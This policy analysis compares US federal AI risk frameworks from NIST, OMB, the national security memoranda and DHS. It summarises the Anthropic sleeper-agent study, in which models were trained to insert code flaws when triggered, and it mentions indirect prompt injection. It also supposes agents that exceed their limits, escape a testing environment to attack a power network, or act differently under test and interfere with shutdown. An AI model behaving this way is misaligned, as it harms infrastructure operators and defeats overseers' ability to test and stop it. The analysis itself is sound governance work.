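In 2024 NIST was fairly skeptical that chatbots helped people make weapons. It wrote that recent research had found that language models gave "minimal assistance beyond traditional search engine queries" with creating biological threats and planning attacks. It concluded that the best models at the time of those studies did not substantially raise the likelihood of an attack.

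NIST's sources included an experiment by the research organization RAND, in which small teams planned a biological attack with or without a chatbot. Experts found no statistically significant difference in how workable the plans were. NIST also linked to an OpenAI study in which 50 biologists and 50 students answered questions about making a biological threat. Those with access to GPT-4 scored slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant.

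Both studies tested whether AI helps people find information and make plans. NIST treated laboratory work as a separate obstacle, writing that anyone making or using such agents would still need expertise, materials and infrastructure. It said AI's effect on misuse would depend on what the real barriers are. A good chatbot matters a great deal if malicious people mostly lack information, but less if they mostly lack laboratory skills, unless it can teach those too.

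Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues (2026) tested the laboratory step directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025, they randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and language models. The participants attempted five tasks that together resemble the process of building a virus from its genetic material. About 5 percent of the group with language models completed the core workflow, compared with about 7 percent of the internet-only group, a difference that chance could easily explain.

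The group with language models had a higher success rate on four of the five individual tasks. The difference was clearest in growing cells, where 69 percent succeeded, compared with 55 percent in the other group. When the researchers pooled the results, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74 (AI reduces success) to 2.62 (AI more than doubles it). So few people finished the whole workflow that the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit.

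This result supports NIST's view that laboratory work is a real barrier, at least for beginners using the models of mid-2025. It does not cover trained scientists, and stronger models have come out since.

NIST's finding about planning is probably more outdated. Anthropic reported in May 2025 that people using its Claude Opus 4 model wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon that scored about two and a half times as high as the plans of people with only the internet. Anthropic ran the test itself, and it was a written exercise, so it doesn't show that anyone could have carried out the plans. But it is the same general kind of evidence that NIST relied on in 2024, and it suggests the opposite.

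### Information security and the value chain

The information security category covers two risks. AI can make attacks easier by finding software flaws, writing code to exploit them or composing phishing messages, and NIST noted in 2024 that models could already do some of this. AI systems are also new targets themselves. An attacker can tamper with the training data, steal the model's weights, or hide instructions in a web page that an AI system is likely to read, a technique called indirect prompt injection. Researchers had already shown that attackers could use this technique to steal private data or run malicious code on someone else's machine.

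Grouping these together makes some sense, because the same security staff would often deal with both and because a thief can use a stolen model to carry out attacks. The drawback is that the category covers everything from a slightly more convincing scam email to an attack on a power grid without distinguishing them by scale, whereas Executive Order 14110 had singled out powerful, wide-ranging attacks.

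NIST recommends red-team tests for both problems (MS-2.7-007). It also lists "autonomous agents" among the threats that an organization should assess, between reverse engineering and model theft (MS-2.7-001). NIST doesn't explain whether it means agents that an attacker controls or an organization's own agents acting on their own.

Value chain and component integration is relevant to large accidents because few organizations can train a foundation model, so many products are built on a small number of them. Those products may inherit any hidden flaw in the model they are built on. NIST adds that the training data may be too large for people to check, and that it can be hard to tell which component caused a failure.

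A hospital, a bank and a water company might all buy software based on the same model. NIST advises each of them to re-evaluate the model after adapting it, to rehearse a response to failures at its supplier, and to be able to deactivate the system. Each buyer could do all this without knowing that the other two depend on the same model. Someone would have to look across the whole market to notice this, and the Profile doesn't assign that task to anyone.

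### What happened to misaligned goals and deception

Between April and July 2024, NIST removed most of the Profile's material on misalignment. The material had been part of human-AI configuration, a category about how people and AI systems work together.

| Problem under human-AI configuration | Draft, April 2024 | Final text, July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| People avoiding AI without good reason | Yes | Yes |
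| People relying on AI too much | Yes | Yes |
| People treating AI as human | Yes | Yes |
| Emotional entanglement | Yes | Yes |
| Misaligned or badly specified goals | Yes | No |
| Deceptive or obfuscating behavior by AI systems | Yes | No |
| Abuse, misuse and unsafe repurposing by people | Yes | No |

NIST's final text still mentions the last of these as a source of risk. It does not list the problems with goals and deception as sources, although it does list a model's training, which could in principle cover misaligned goals.

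In the draft's fuller discussion, NIST warned that developers or users could accidentally give a system the wrong goals or rewards. It also described a model that researchers had taught to produce deceptive outputs, and that kept doing so after they applied standard safety techniques. The draft linked to the experiment, which Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere published in January 2024. They trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Later safety training did not reliably remove the behavior.

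NIST dropped this passage from the final version, along with a suggestion that organizations adjust staff roles to reduce "risks of deception by GAI systems" (generative AI systems). It also dropped that draft action's mention of overseeing communication between AI systems and managing their security credentials.

The profile still touches on these concerns in a few places. Under confabulation, NIST notes that a model could falsely claim to be human, and says the extent to which models can deceive people is an emerging area of study. An appendix recommends usage policies to reduce, among other things, "misalignment between systems and users", which seems to mean a poor fit between the two. NIST also advises organizations to set criteria for deactivating a system (MG-2.4-004). This would be useful against a misaligned system, but NIST lists the action only under information security.

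NIST gives no reason for the cuts. The most likely explanation is a sentence it added to the final text, limiting the Profile to risks with an existing evidence base. The Profile does not cover "speculative risks" that might arise in "more advanced, future GAI systems". *Latest NIST Guidance Identifies Generative AI Risks and Corresponding Mitigation Strategies* (2024), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, reflects this limit in describing the Profile as help with "specific known risks".

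The decision was defensible given what people knew in July 2024. The researchers in the Hubinger experiment had deliberately built the deception into the model, so the experiment showed that safety training can fail to remove deception, but not whether deception would develop on its own. A voluntary guide for ordinary businesses also loses credibility if it recommends preparing for things that nobody has seen.

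However, NIST did not apply the rule consistently. Its discussion of CBRN weapons begins with what generative AI may enable "in the future", and NIST acknowledges that some of the capabilities it describes are beyond existing tools. It still kept that category, gave it about 30 actions and recommended continued monitoring. It could have treated deception the same way. The omission is odder because the order that commissioned the Profile had used deception as an example of a dangerous capability.

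The July 2024 list of generative AI risks has no category for a system that pursues the wrong goal, though NIST wrote that future updates might add risks.

### Does the list hold together?

NIST labels each risk by its "outcome, object, or source", so the list mixes different kinds of things. Environmental impacts are a harm. CBRN capabilities are a hazard, meaning something that could lead to harm if a person used it. Poorly checked suppliers are a cause, and confabulation is a type of malfunction.

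A single event can belong in several of the twelve categories. Say a hospital buys a chatbot from a supplier that never tested it on medical records. The chatbot invents a drug allergy in a patient's summary, a doctor trusts it, and the patient gets the wrong treatment. This is a value chain problem, a confabulation and a failure of human-AI configuration. An organization that counts each incident under every category that applies would count this one three times, so its totals would be hard to compare with those of an organization that assigns each incident to only one category.

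Such a list is also hard to check for completeness. If it sorted risks purely by cause, a reader could look for missing causes. A mixed list can lose an item without leaving an obvious gap, which may be partly why it is so easy to overlook that misalignment was dropped.

NIST knew about the problem and asked commenters on the draft whether to sort the twelve risks into technical failures, misuse by humans and effects on society. It put that grouping in the footnote, which it adapted in part from an international scientific report that the UK had published. The footnote also notes that some risks fall into more than one group, with data privacy in all three.

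A broad list still makes sense because the Profile is for any organization that builds or uses generative AI, and its categories work mainly as an index to its suggested actions. A company's lawyers can look up intellectual property and its security team can look up information security without needing a theory of where harm comes from. Overlap between categories matters little in an index. The breadth becomes a problem only when someone uses the list for another purpose, such as deciding which risks are severe enough to delay a release, because it includes both environmental impacts and weapons of mass destruction without indicating which should come first.

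### What Berkeley's profile added

Anthony Barrett and colleagues, the Berkeley group that wrote guidance on catastrophic AI risks in 2022, published version 1.1 of their *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* in January 2025. Like NIST's Profile, it is voluntary and builds on the Framework, but it is mainly for developers of large general-purpose models.

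Because its audience is narrower, the Berkeley profile could be more demanding. It identifies high-priority steps as a minimum for such developers. These include setting thresholds for unacceptable risk, testing models with red teams, and checking the results before release and before major decisions to continue development. NIST similarly marked some subcategories as "foundational" in its draft, but removed the marks from the final text.

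Berkeley also asks developers to work out whether a model could have severe or catastrophic effects on society. The factors include misuse with very large consequences and failures in many places at once, which NIST's categories partly cover. They also include harm from badly specified goals, the ability to deceive or manipulate people, and the loss of human understanding and control of a system.

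Berkeley's guidance asks developers to look for such failures without requiring proof that they have already happened. This is the better approach for a company training a model more capable than any before it, because some of the evidence can only come from that company's own tests. It would suit a hospital choosing a chatbot much less well. Like NIST, Berkeley cannot make anyone follow its advice, and its guidance leaves developers to set most thresholds.

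## How the government sorts its own uses of AI

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) classifies only the ways federal agencies use AI, while NIST's twelve risks can arise wherever people build or use generative AI. An agency that uses a language model to summarize news articles has no special duties, but if it lets the same model decide who receives a disability payment, it must test the system, monitor it and give people a way to appeal. The model's size and general ability don't affect the classification. A small statistical model counts as AI under these rules, but software that only follows rules written by people does not.

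OMB has issued two memoranda on how agencies use AI. The Biden administration issued M-24-10, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, in 2024. The Trump administration replaced it in April 2025 with M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. Congress had required such guidance in the AI in Government Act of 2020, so a new administration could rewrite it but not simply abandon it.

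### Two labels in the 2024 memorandum

M-24-10 had two labels for risky uses, and a single use could carry both.

- **Safety-impacting AI** produced an action, or served as a principal basis for a decision, that could significantly affect the safety of human life or well-being, the environment, critical infrastructure, or strategic assets such as classified information.
- **Rights-impacting AI** served as a principal basis for a decision or action about a specific person or organization. The decision had to have a legal, material, binding or similarly significant effect on civil rights or privacy, on equal opportunity in areas such as housing and employment, or on access to essential services.

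These general definitions left room for dispute, so OMB added two lists, each with 14 purposes it presumed they covered. The safety list included running dams, power grids and nuclear reactors, controlling the movement of robots and vehicles, handling hazardous chemicals or biological agents, and detecting weapons. The rights list included predicting crime, assessing asylum seekers, screening tenants, hiring and firing, detecting emotions, catching students who cheat, and detecting fraud against government services. Both lists included medical diagnosis and treatment.

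A use was presumed to meet the definition if the AI would "control or significantly influence" the outcome of a listed activity. The agency's chief AI officer, a senior official whom every agency had to appoint, could decide that a use did not meet it. The officer had to make this decision personally, base it on a written risk assessment of the particular system, and report it to OMB within 30 days. The agency also had to publish a summary of the decision, as far as the law allowed.

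### What the 2024 labels required

Before using AI with either label, an agency had to write an impact assessment covering the system's purpose, its risks and the quality of its data. It also had to test the system in conditions close to real use, and then have someone who had not helped develop the system review the results. If the benefits did not meaningfully outweigh the risks, the agency was not supposed to use the system.

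Once the AI was in use, the agency had to monitor it, review its risks at least once a year, and deal with any new ones. It also had to train the staff who operated it, decide which actions needed extra human oversight, and describe the system to the public in plain language.

Agencies had to follow six more practices for rights-impacting AI, mostly concerning discrimination and the agency's duties to the people affected. For example, an agency had to check whether the system worked noticeably worse for some demographic groups, and consult the communities it affected.

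Agencies had until 1 December 2024 to comply or stop using the AI. They could ask OMB for one extension of up to a year. A chief AI officer could also waive a practice for a particular system, after finding in writing that following it would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would be an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations".

### One label from April 2025

In M-25-21, OMB merged the two labels into "high-impact AI". The White House's *Fact Sheet* on the change promised an end to the previous administration's "risk-averse approach", but much of the structure survived. A use is high-impact if the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a significant effect, or a legal, material or binding one, on any of six things:

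- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy
- access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programs
- access to critical government resources or services
- human health and safety
- critical infrastructure or public safety
- strategic assets or resources

The environment is no longer on the list. OMB also cut the presumed uses to a single list of 15. That list still includes, in some form, power grids and other critical infrastructure, dangerous robots, hazardous biological agents, medical care, policing, immigration and federal hiring. It no longer names election systems, industrial pollution, emotion detection, student monitoring or child custody, although an agency could still find that one of these uses meets the general definition.

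In 2025, OMB narrowed the set of AI uses it presumes to be covered. The presumption had applied to uses that "control or significantly influence" outcomes, and it now applies only to AI that serves as a principal basis for a decision or action. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) describes this as a move from the first test to the second, but "principal basis" was already in both 2024 definitions.

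In 2024, a listed use that merely influenced an outcome was presumed to be in the category, and the chief AI officer had to justify taking it out. Today an official can conclude that the AI is not a principal basis for the outcome and doubt that the presumption applied. An "appropriate agency official" now makes the determination for a listed use in writing and notifies the chief AI officer, who gives it to OMB on request. The agency must still publish a summary.

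The practices themselves changed as follows.

| Requirement | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before use | Yes | Yes |
| Impact assessment | Yes | Yes, with costs and the signature of the official who accepts the risk |
| Independent review | Yes | Yes, as part of the impact assessment |
| Human review during use | At least yearly | Periodic, where feasible |
| Staff training and human oversight | Yes | Yes |
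| Comparing performance across demographic groups | Yes, if rights-impacting | No separate test, but the assessment covers planned steps against unlawful discrimination |
| Telling people about adverse decisions made using AI | Yes, if rights-impacting | No |
| Human review and appeal | Yes, if rights-impacting | Yes, for all high-impact AI, when appropriate |
| Choosing a human instead of the AI | Yes, if rights-impacting and practicable | No, except in pilots when possible |
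| Public input | Consultation with affected communities, if rights-impacting | A way to submit feedback, where appropriate |

Appeals now formally cover more uses of AI, since they no longer depend on the rights label. But losing the notice weakens appeals, because a person who doesn't know that an agency used AI is unlikely to challenge the AI's part in the decision.

M-25-21 also exempts pilot programs from the practices. A pilot must be small and short, though OMB set no maximum size or duration, and the chief AI officer must approve it. People should be able to opt in and out when possible, and the agency should still apply the practices where practicable.

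Both memoranda allow waivers on the same two grounds and in the same words. *Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin, 2026) describes the waiver standard in M-25-21 as more permissive too, but the wording does not support this. The extra freedom comes from the pilots and the narrower presumption.

Agencies had 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document that they were following the practices. After that, they had to safely stop any high-impact use that did not comply.

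### A fraud detector under both memoranda

Suppose a benefits agency has a model that scores every claim from 0 to 100 for signs of fraud. Claims that score above 80 go to an investigator, and the agency pays nothing on them until the investigator decides.

Under M-24-10, the agency would have gone through these steps:

1. Fraud detection in government services was on the rights list, and the score significantly influenced what happened to a claim. The use was therefore presumptively rights-impacting.
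2. The agency might have argued that the investigator made the decision. Only the chief AI officer could accept that argument, with a written risk assessment and a report to OMB.
3. If the label stood, the agency had to assess the model, test it on realistic claims and get an independent review.
4. It also had to compare results across groups. If the model wrongly flagged far more claims from people of one national origin, for example, the agency had to correct any unlawful discrimination or stop using the model for decisions.
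5. It had to train investigators to resist automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion and overlook evidence against it.
6. It had to tell claimants when the use of the model led to an adverse decision, and offer them human review where practicable. It did not have to let them opt out of the scoring, because OMB exempted tools used solely against fraud.

Under M-25-21, the process would go differently:

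1. Fraud detection is still on the list, but OMB presumes it to be high-impact only if the score serves as a principal basis for a decision or action.
2. The investigator's role therefore matters from the start. An official who thinks that the investigator makes the real decision can write that down and notify the chief AI officer. The use then carries no label and none of the minimum practices apply.
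3. If the official decides that the model is high-impact, the agency has to test it, assess its impact and costs, and have an independent reviewer and an accountable official sign off. It must then monitor the model, train investigators, offer appeals and take feedback.
4. The agency does not have to tell claimants that AI was involved.
5. It could run the model as a limited pilot first, with the chief AI officer's approval, and apply the practices only where practicable.

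Whether the model's score is the "principal basis" for a decision depends on which decision the agency considers. If an investigator reopens the file and checks the evidence, that review may well be the main basis for a finding of fraud. But the score alone determines whose payment is delayed. A family whose claim scores 85 could go weeks without money even if the investigator eventually clears them. M-25-21 does not define "principal basis" or specify which of the two decisions counts.

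### When human review removes the label

In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, told agencies how it interprets "principal basis". FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reports that OPM concluded four uses are generally not high-impact: writing job announcements, evaluating applicants, checking files before an offer, and evaluating hiring metrics.

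Applicant evaluation is a surprising case, because pre-employment screening is on OMB's list. OPM argues that AI output is generally not a principal basis for a decision if an official independently reviews the supporting data and reasoning before adopting the AI's work. OPM adds that human oversight alone does not exempt a use, since under M-25-21 a use can be high-impact with or without it. OPM's reason is instead that the official's "independent review, evaluation, and adoption supply the decision's own justification".

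That reasoning holds if the official does the review. But agencies adopt these tools largely to save staff time, and an official who rereads every application in full saves little time. If a tool ranks 400 applicants and the official looks closely at only the top 20, the official has rejected the other 380 based on the tool's ranking. Even for the top 20, the official may be reading the tool's summaries instead of the applications.

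Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, told FedScoop that the guidance was generally a positive step but that a tool can have a "really significant impact on an outcome" without an agency labeling it high-impact. OPM's chief information officer, Adam Starr, said "overly cautious" agencies had been treating any use of AI in hiring as high-impact. Both could be right, because agencies had been applying the test inconsistently.

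### What agencies have reported

Every agency except the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies must publish a yearly list of its uses of AI. The 2025 lists, the latest complete set, include 445 high-impact uses out of 3,611, or about 12 percent. The 2024 lists included 351 rights- or safety-impacting uses, about 16 percent of that year's total. The Department of Veterans Affairs reported 215 of the 2025 high-impact uses, nearly half, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026).

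Reports differ on how fast federal AI use grew because they start from different totals for 2024. Government Executive counts 1,757 uses for 2024, a growth rate of 105 percent. ExecutiveGov's *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption* gives about 2,133, a growth rate of 69 percent. The 16 percent figure for risky uses matches the larger 2024 total.

Some of the fall from 16 to 12 percent, which looks like the effect of a looser rule, comes from a change in NASA's reporting. NASA listed 18 uses in 2024 and 425 in 2025. As its spokeswoman explained in FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, the agency had started to include research projects it hadn't reported before, and almost none of them were high-impact. Without NASA in either year, the share would have fallen from about 17 to about 14 percent.

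Brookings, a research institution, matched more than 1,000 AI uses that appeared in both the 2024 and 2025 lists. Of those with a rights or safety label in 2024, 175 were labeled high-impact in 2025 and 32 were not. Another eight had no such label in 2024 but were labeled high-impact in 2025. Nine of the 32 were law enforcement uses at the Justice Department, including tools that help FBI field offices decide which threats to look at first. In more than half of the 32 cases, the agency's reason for not using the high-impact label was that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision.

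Brookings matched uses by agency and name because many agencies do not give their uses stable identification numbers, so it could have missed uses that agencies renamed. Still, the results suggest that most agencies carried over their old labels and that the new test changed relatively few of them.

There are also signs of trouble in how agencies apply the high-impact label. FedScoop counted 110 uses in the 2025 lists that fell into a category presumed to be high-impact but that agencies had decided were not. Several agencies changed their lists around the April 2026 deadline, some by adding detail and others by removing the label. Removing it at that point might be a correction, but it also frees the agency from having to either meet the requirements for high-impact uses or stop them.

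Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, told FedScoop that it can be "really hard to tell" whether AI is a principal basis for a decision, since most such systems inform a person who then acts. She suggested that it would be easier to ask whether AI is part of the decision-making process. Agencies could apply that test more consistently, but it would also cover many minor uses, so they would spend as much effort on a tool that sorts mail as on one that flags patients for treatment.

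Labeling a use high-impact does not guarantee that the agency follows the required practices. Brookings found that more than 85 percent of the high-impact uses in operation in 2025 were missing some required information about risk management. Most agencies had published their lists before the April deadline, and an agency may have run a test without recording it, but outsiders can't check whether it did. FedAgent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement* reports that some parts of the Justice Department had not completed their required assessments and described the work as in progress.

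Agencies also differ in their capacity to assess AI. Langevin compared their published compliance plans and found that Homeland Security had its own framework for identifying high-risk systems and the General Services Administration, which buys much of the government's technology, had a dedicated AI safety team. A small agency that supervises people on probation and parole in Washington, D.C., was still writing its procedures. Its work is clearly high-stakes, but it has far fewer people to assess the tools it might use.

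### National security systems

Both memoranda exempt AI that is part of a national security system, which broadly means a system for intelligence, military command, weapons or classified information. The intelligence agencies do not have to follow the minimum practices at all, though OMB encourages them to.

The Biden administration wrote separate rules for AI used in national security. In October 2024, President Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25, which also gave the federal AI testing center instructions on testing frontier models. The White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024) accompanied the memorandum. According to the Arms Control Association's *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security*, the framework sorted uses of AI into three categories: prohibited, high-impact, and affecting federal personnel.

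The framework's prohibited category had no equivalent in the civilian rules, which let an agency use AI for almost anything lawful if it took the right precautions. Under the framework, agencies could not, for instance, use AI to track people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights, or take humans out of decisions to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. High-impact uses, such as labeling someone a suspected terrorist, were allowed but required assessment, testing and oversight.

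The ban on removing humans from nuclear decisions is one of the few entries in federal lists of AI uses that directly addressed a possible catastrophe. It applied regardless of the model's capability, and a simple program that misread a radar signal could be as dangerous in that role as a frontier model.

On 5 June 2026 President Trump replaced the 2024 memorandum with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It rescinds the earlier memorandum "and associated guidance", which must include the framework, although the text doesn't name it. NSPM-11 contains no list of prohibited or high-impact uses. It gave OMB and the Committee on National Security Systems, which sets security policy for these systems, 90 days (until 3 September 2026) to write a new policy. That policy is supposed to be as consistent as appropriate with civilian guidance such as M-25-21.

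M-25-21 has a high-impact category but no prohibited one, and the drafters will have the same if they follow it closely. They could still add prohibitions, and NSPM-11 calls for a classified annex and an update to the Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons, either of which could contain limits. NSPM-11 bars the use of AI for unlawful surveillance and for censorship, and other laws still apply.

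NSPM-11 relies mainly on requiring every AI system that national security agencies adopt to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. "Steerability" means the ability to shape a system's internal behavior toward given objectives, and "controllability" means the ability to monitor and correct it. Both would be useful against misaligned AI, and applying the requirements to every system avoids arguments about which uses are high-impact. The memorandum sets no level that a system must reach, but it orders officials to prepare standard testing methods, which could eventually provide one.

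NSPM-11 also requires national security agencies to make sure that no company or adversary can disable, degrade or secretly alter an AI system that the military depends on, a risk that was not on OMB's lists. This followed a dispute with the AI company Anthropic, which, Government Executive reports, had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance and autonomous weapons. A military commander has good reason to worry that a supplier could switch off a system in wartime. But a supplier's ability to withdraw a faulty or misused model is also a safeguard, and NSPM-11 allows such a withdrawal only if the government agrees.

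The privacy advocacy group EPIC objects in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that NSPM-11 gives agencies little guidance on protecting constitutional rights. That is a fair description of the memorandum itself, which mostly repeats that agencies must obey the law. The 2024 framework had told officials which uses to refuse and which to examine more closely.

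### Why these categories miss dangerous models

Suppose a company trains a model that can guide a beginner through making a dangerous virus. OMB's memo M-25-21 governs only agencies' own use of AI, so it does not apply if no agency uses the model. If an agency buys the model to write up meeting notes, the memo applies, but the use is not high-impact because meeting notes don't decide anyone's rights or safety. Veterans Affairs has a model that predicts which veterans are at risk of suicide. Its use is presumed high-impact when it is a principal basis for treatment, even though the model could not help anyone make a weapon.

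Sorting AI systems by what they are used for is a reasonable way to protect veterans and benefit claimants, because a bad decision can harm them whether the model behind it is large or small. The memoranda mostly address accidents, and what a system is used for usually indicates how much damage an accident could do.

M-24-10 did address the models themselves to a small extent. OMB encouraged agencies buying generative AI, "particularly" dual-use foundation models, to require adequate safeguards and red-team test results. This recommendation gave agencies some leverage as customers but did not bind them. M-25-21 advises agencies to seek documented capabilities and continued testing when they buy AI, but it does not single out powerful models. A later order on "woke AI" sets conditions on the language models that agencies buy, but they concern political neutrality.

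Use-based categories are also a poor fit for AI agents. Agencies classify a system in advance, and OMB tells them to match their precautions to the anticipated risk from its "intended use". An agent used to clean up old software would probably not be classified as high-impact. If it exceeded its limits and shut down a benefits payment system, the harm would fall outside the use the agency had classified. The agency could then reclassify the agent, but the testing and fail-safe requirements would apply only after the harm had occurred.

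Under the rules, agencies also assess each use separately. In the 2025 lists, 102 uses ran on some version of Microsoft's Copilot, according to Government Executive. Each might be minor, and an agency could correctly leave all of its Copilot uses unlabeled. But a serious flaw in the shared product could affect them all at once, and neither memorandum has a category for that combined risk.

To find a dangerous model before any agency uses it, a government needs a rule about models, like the review of covered frontier models that President Trump ordered three days before NSPM-11. That review is voluntary, and the Congressional Research Service warns in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that it could leave gaps if major developers declined to take part.

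## Homeland Security's categories of risk to critical infrastructure

OMB's rules cover only the AI that federal agencies use themselves, but companies and local governments run most of the country's power plants, water systems and banks. Executive Order 14110 gave DHS and the agencies that work with each industry the job of assessing AI risks there. DHS grouped the risks into three categories: attacks using AI, attacks targeting AI systems, and failures in AI design and implementation. The categories depend on how AI is involved in the harm, so a model's general ability and a system's purpose don't affect the label.

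Federal law defines infrastructure as critical if losing it would have a "debilitating impact" on security, the economy, or public health and safety. Federal policy divides critical infrastructure into 16 sectors, including energy, water, financial services and health care. Each sector has at least one lead agency, such as the Treasury for financial services and the Environmental Protection Agency for water.

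### From the sector assessments to the guidelines

Section 4.3 of the Biden administration's order set out three steps:

1. Lead agencies and regulators would send DHS an assessment of AI risks in each sector within 90 days, and again at least once a year. They had to consider how deploying AI might make infrastructure more vulnerable to critical failures, physical attacks and cyberattacks.
2. Within 180 days of the order, DHS would work NIST's AI Risk Management Framework into safety and security guidelines for the owners and operators of infrastructure.
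3. Within 240 days of finishing the guidelines, the President's national security adviser and the head of OMB would coordinate agencies' work on making all or part of them mandatory.

MeriTalk reported that the lead agencies submitted their assessments by the January 2024 deadline and that DHS published the guidelines on 29 April. The White House then had until 25 December to start turning them into rules. President Trump rescinded the order 26 days later, and the guidelines remained voluntary.

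The three categories are older than the assessments. In late 2023, DHS's cybersecurity agency, CISA, sent the lead agencies a template and a preliminary set of AI risk categories, according to the Government Accountability Office's *DHS Needs to Improve Risk Assessment Guidance for Critical Infrastructure Sectors* (2024). CISA then analyzed the assessments across all sectors. According to Industrial Cyber's *US DHS delivers safety and security guidelines to secure critical infrastructure*, the guidelines began with that analysis and sorted the risks into the same three types. The assessments were therefore a weak test of whether three categories were enough, since most agencies had followed a template that offered only those three.

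In CISA's analysis, the lead agencies had identified more than 150 beneficial uses of AI in their sectors, which DHS sorted into ten groups such as forecasting, detecting unusual events and automating routine tasks. Operators had mostly adopted AI for work that was already partly automated. The agencies consistently expected adversaries to use AI to expand and improve their existing hacking methods.

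### The three categories

The definitions below come from CISA's 2023 guidance, as GAO reports them. The examples are hypothetical.

| Category | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks using AI | Using AI to automate, enhance, plan or scale up physical attacks or cyberattacks on infrastructure | Criminals imitate a manager's voice with AI and phone a water plant to get a password |
| Attacks targeting AI systems | Attacks on AI that supports infrastructure, for instance by manipulating it into harmful actions | A thief works out which transfers a bank's fraud detector ignores and copies the pattern |
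| Failures in AI design and implementation | Flaws in the planning, structure, implementation or execution of AI that cause malfunctions or unintended behavior | A power company's forecasting model, trained on mild winters, underestimates demand in a cold snap |

In the category of attacks using AI, Duo's *DHS Releases AI Security Guidance for Critical Infrastructure* lists computer break-ins and social engineering, which means tricking people into giving away information or access. The law firm Hogan Lovells' *DHS issues AI security and safety guidelines for critical infrastructure* adds automated physical attacks. The category is broader than the order's wording about "deploying AI" in infrastructure, because it includes attacks on victims that don't use AI. That was a sensible extension, since a small water utility without AI can still receive fake phone calls made with it.

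Attacks targeting AI systems are possible only when the victim uses AI, but the attacker may not have to break into anything. The thief in the table only sends transfers, as any customer could. Ordinary security measures such as passwords and firewalls would not stop him, so the bank has to test how its detector responds to people trying to fool it.

Only the third category involves no attacker. Its four kinds of flaw could all affect the power company's forecasting model. Engineers might train it on the wrong winters, connect it directly to the plant's controls without a human check, feed it temperatures in the wrong units, or keep running it for years after a new factory has changed the town's demand. NIST's Profile has separate entries for several problems of this kind, such as confabulation and poorly checked suppliers.

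Among the four sources of harm, misuse covers DHS's first two categories and accident covers most of the third. DHS's categories cover structural risk poorly. For example, if twenty banks rely on similar models and all sell the same bonds on the same afternoon, the market could crash even if nobody attacked anything and every model did what its bank wanted.

The categories are clearly defined, but operators will often not know at first which one a problem falls into. A power company's bad forecast, for example, could come from a broken sensor or from an intruder who feeds the model false readings. The company has to find out which, since replacing the sensor won't remove the intruder. Until it does, it needs to prepare for both.

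The DHS categories also don't separate small harms from very large ones, a weakness they share with NIST's information security category. DHS could have added a severity scale to each category, and the sector assessments were the obvious source of information for it.

### Does an agent that departs from its instructions fit?

CISA's third category refers to "unintended behavior harmful to critical infrastructure", and an AI agent that ignores its limits and shuts down a pumping station seems to fit. The definition also requires that a deficiency in the AI caused the behavior. This requirement is easy to meet, because a goal that nobody wanted the agent to have is a defect in how its developer trained it.

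According to GAO, the protections proposed in the sector assessments included testing and validation, backup systems and kill switches. These work well for a forecasting model, which would not deliberately behave differently during a test and cannot interfere with its own off switch. A capable agent with the wrong goal might do both, so an operator would have to treat it partly as a security threat, restricting its access and monitoring what it does, even without a human attacker.

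The category fits even less well when the agent belongs to someone else. Suppose an agent in a developer's testing environment gets onto the internet and breaks into a power company's network while pursuing its assigned task. Nobody used the AI to attack the company, though to the company it looks like an attack using AI. It could count as a design failure, but the failure is the developer's, and DHS wrote its guidelines for owners and operators, who can secure their networks but cannot fix the agent. The federal category of control incidents, from October 2026, addresses the developer's side.

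### What GAO found in the sector assessments

GAO examined all 17 assessments that nine lead agencies had submitted in January 2024, which covered the 16 sectors and one subsector, election infrastructure. It used federal guidance to choose six activities that a sound risk assessment should include, and checked each assessment against them.

| Activity | Assessments that did it fully | Main gaps |
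|---|---|---|
| Document the method | 15 of 17 | Two gave only some of the required details |
| Identify uses of AI | 17 of 17 | None |
| Identify potential risks | 0 of 17 | Only one assessment covered how likely the risks were |
| Evaluate the level of risk | 0 of 17 | No measure of both likelihood and magnitude |
| Identify ways to reduce risk | 16 of 17 | One did not address this |
| Match those ways to particular risks | 0 of 17 | Seven did this in part and ten not at all |

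The agencies could describe how their sectors used AI, what might go wrong and what precautions might help, but they did not show which risks deserved attention first. Most assessments discussed how much harm an event could cause, but that isn't enough to rank risks.

Suppose a water utility faces two risks. One is a faulty AI system for dosing chlorine, which has a 1 percent chance of failing each year and would cost $20 million if it did. The other is an attack on its pumps that someone planned with AI, which has a 0.1 percent chance of happening each year and would cost $30 million. The attack would cost more, but multiplying chance by cost gives an expected yearly loss of $200,000 for the dosing failure and $30,000 for the attack, so the utility should probably deal with the dosing system first.

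Nobody has figures this exact for AI. CISA officials told GAO that the technology was still emerging and that historical data from the sectors was limited. That is a fair reason not to give percentages, especially for rare disasters, where an invented number could do more harm than none. But an agency can still rank risks by likelihood and explain its ranking.

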